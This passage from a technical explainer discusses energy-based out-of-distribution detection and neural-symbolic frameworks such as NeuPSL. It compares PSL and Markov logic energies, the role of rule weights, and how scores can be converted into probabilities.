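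Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier to give example outliers a high energy. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates familiar images from the example outliers. After fine-tuning, the energy therefore depends on which outliers the training included.

### A general framework

In *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024) use energy-based models to describe systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. The networks turn raw inputs into numbers. A symbolic part then combines these numbers with a candidate answer, known facts and rule weights to compute an energy, which is infinite if the answer breaks a hard rule. *NeuPSL* (2022) set out an earlier version of this framework and showed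 that two established systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, fit it.

Dickens and colleagues distinguish three ways of connecting the two parts:

- The networks' outputs can be the answers themselves. The rules then measure violations but cannot correct them, as in Kirchheim and Ortmeier's detector.
- The outputs can be starting estimates that the rules may overrule, as when PSL lowered "stop sign" to 0.48.
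- A network can choose or write the rules, for example when a language model turns a word problem into a logic program. LogicAD comes close to this.

The connection also affects training. A small change in a probability usually leaves the top label unchanged, so an energy based on top labels gives the network no gradient to learn from, while graded truth can provide one. Requiring some answers to be exactly true or false makes the problem non-convex, but Dickens and colleagues report that modern solvers often find good solutions quickly at practical scales.

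Their framework is mainly about prediction, which means finding the answer with the lowest energy for one input. Outlier detection compares energies between inputs. Adding a number that depends only on the input to its energies leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can reverse the ranking of the inputs. An energy that predicts well may therefore be poor at detecting outliers.

### When does the choice matter?

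If the networks are nearly certain of every label, PSL and Markov logic give almost the same energy for the same clauses and weights, as in the last row of the table. The choice between them matters more when probabilities are close to 0.5, and graded truth is then worth using only if those probabilities are reliable. If a shape network wrongly gives "circle" a probability of 0.99 for a real stop sign, either method adds nearly the full weight of the violated rule to the sign's energy.

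Weights matter most where exceptions are common, as with faces, and hardly matter where familiar images almost never break a rule, as with traffic signs.

All three graded scores can rank images, but only Markov logic directly gives probabilities for true-or-false statements. In PSL, a best state with "stop sign" at 0.48 does not mean a 48% chance of a stop sign. An operator can convert any of these scores into a survival probability, the share of familiar images that have a score at least as high. But the probability that an image is unfamiliar also depends on how common unfamiliar images are and what scores they tend to get.
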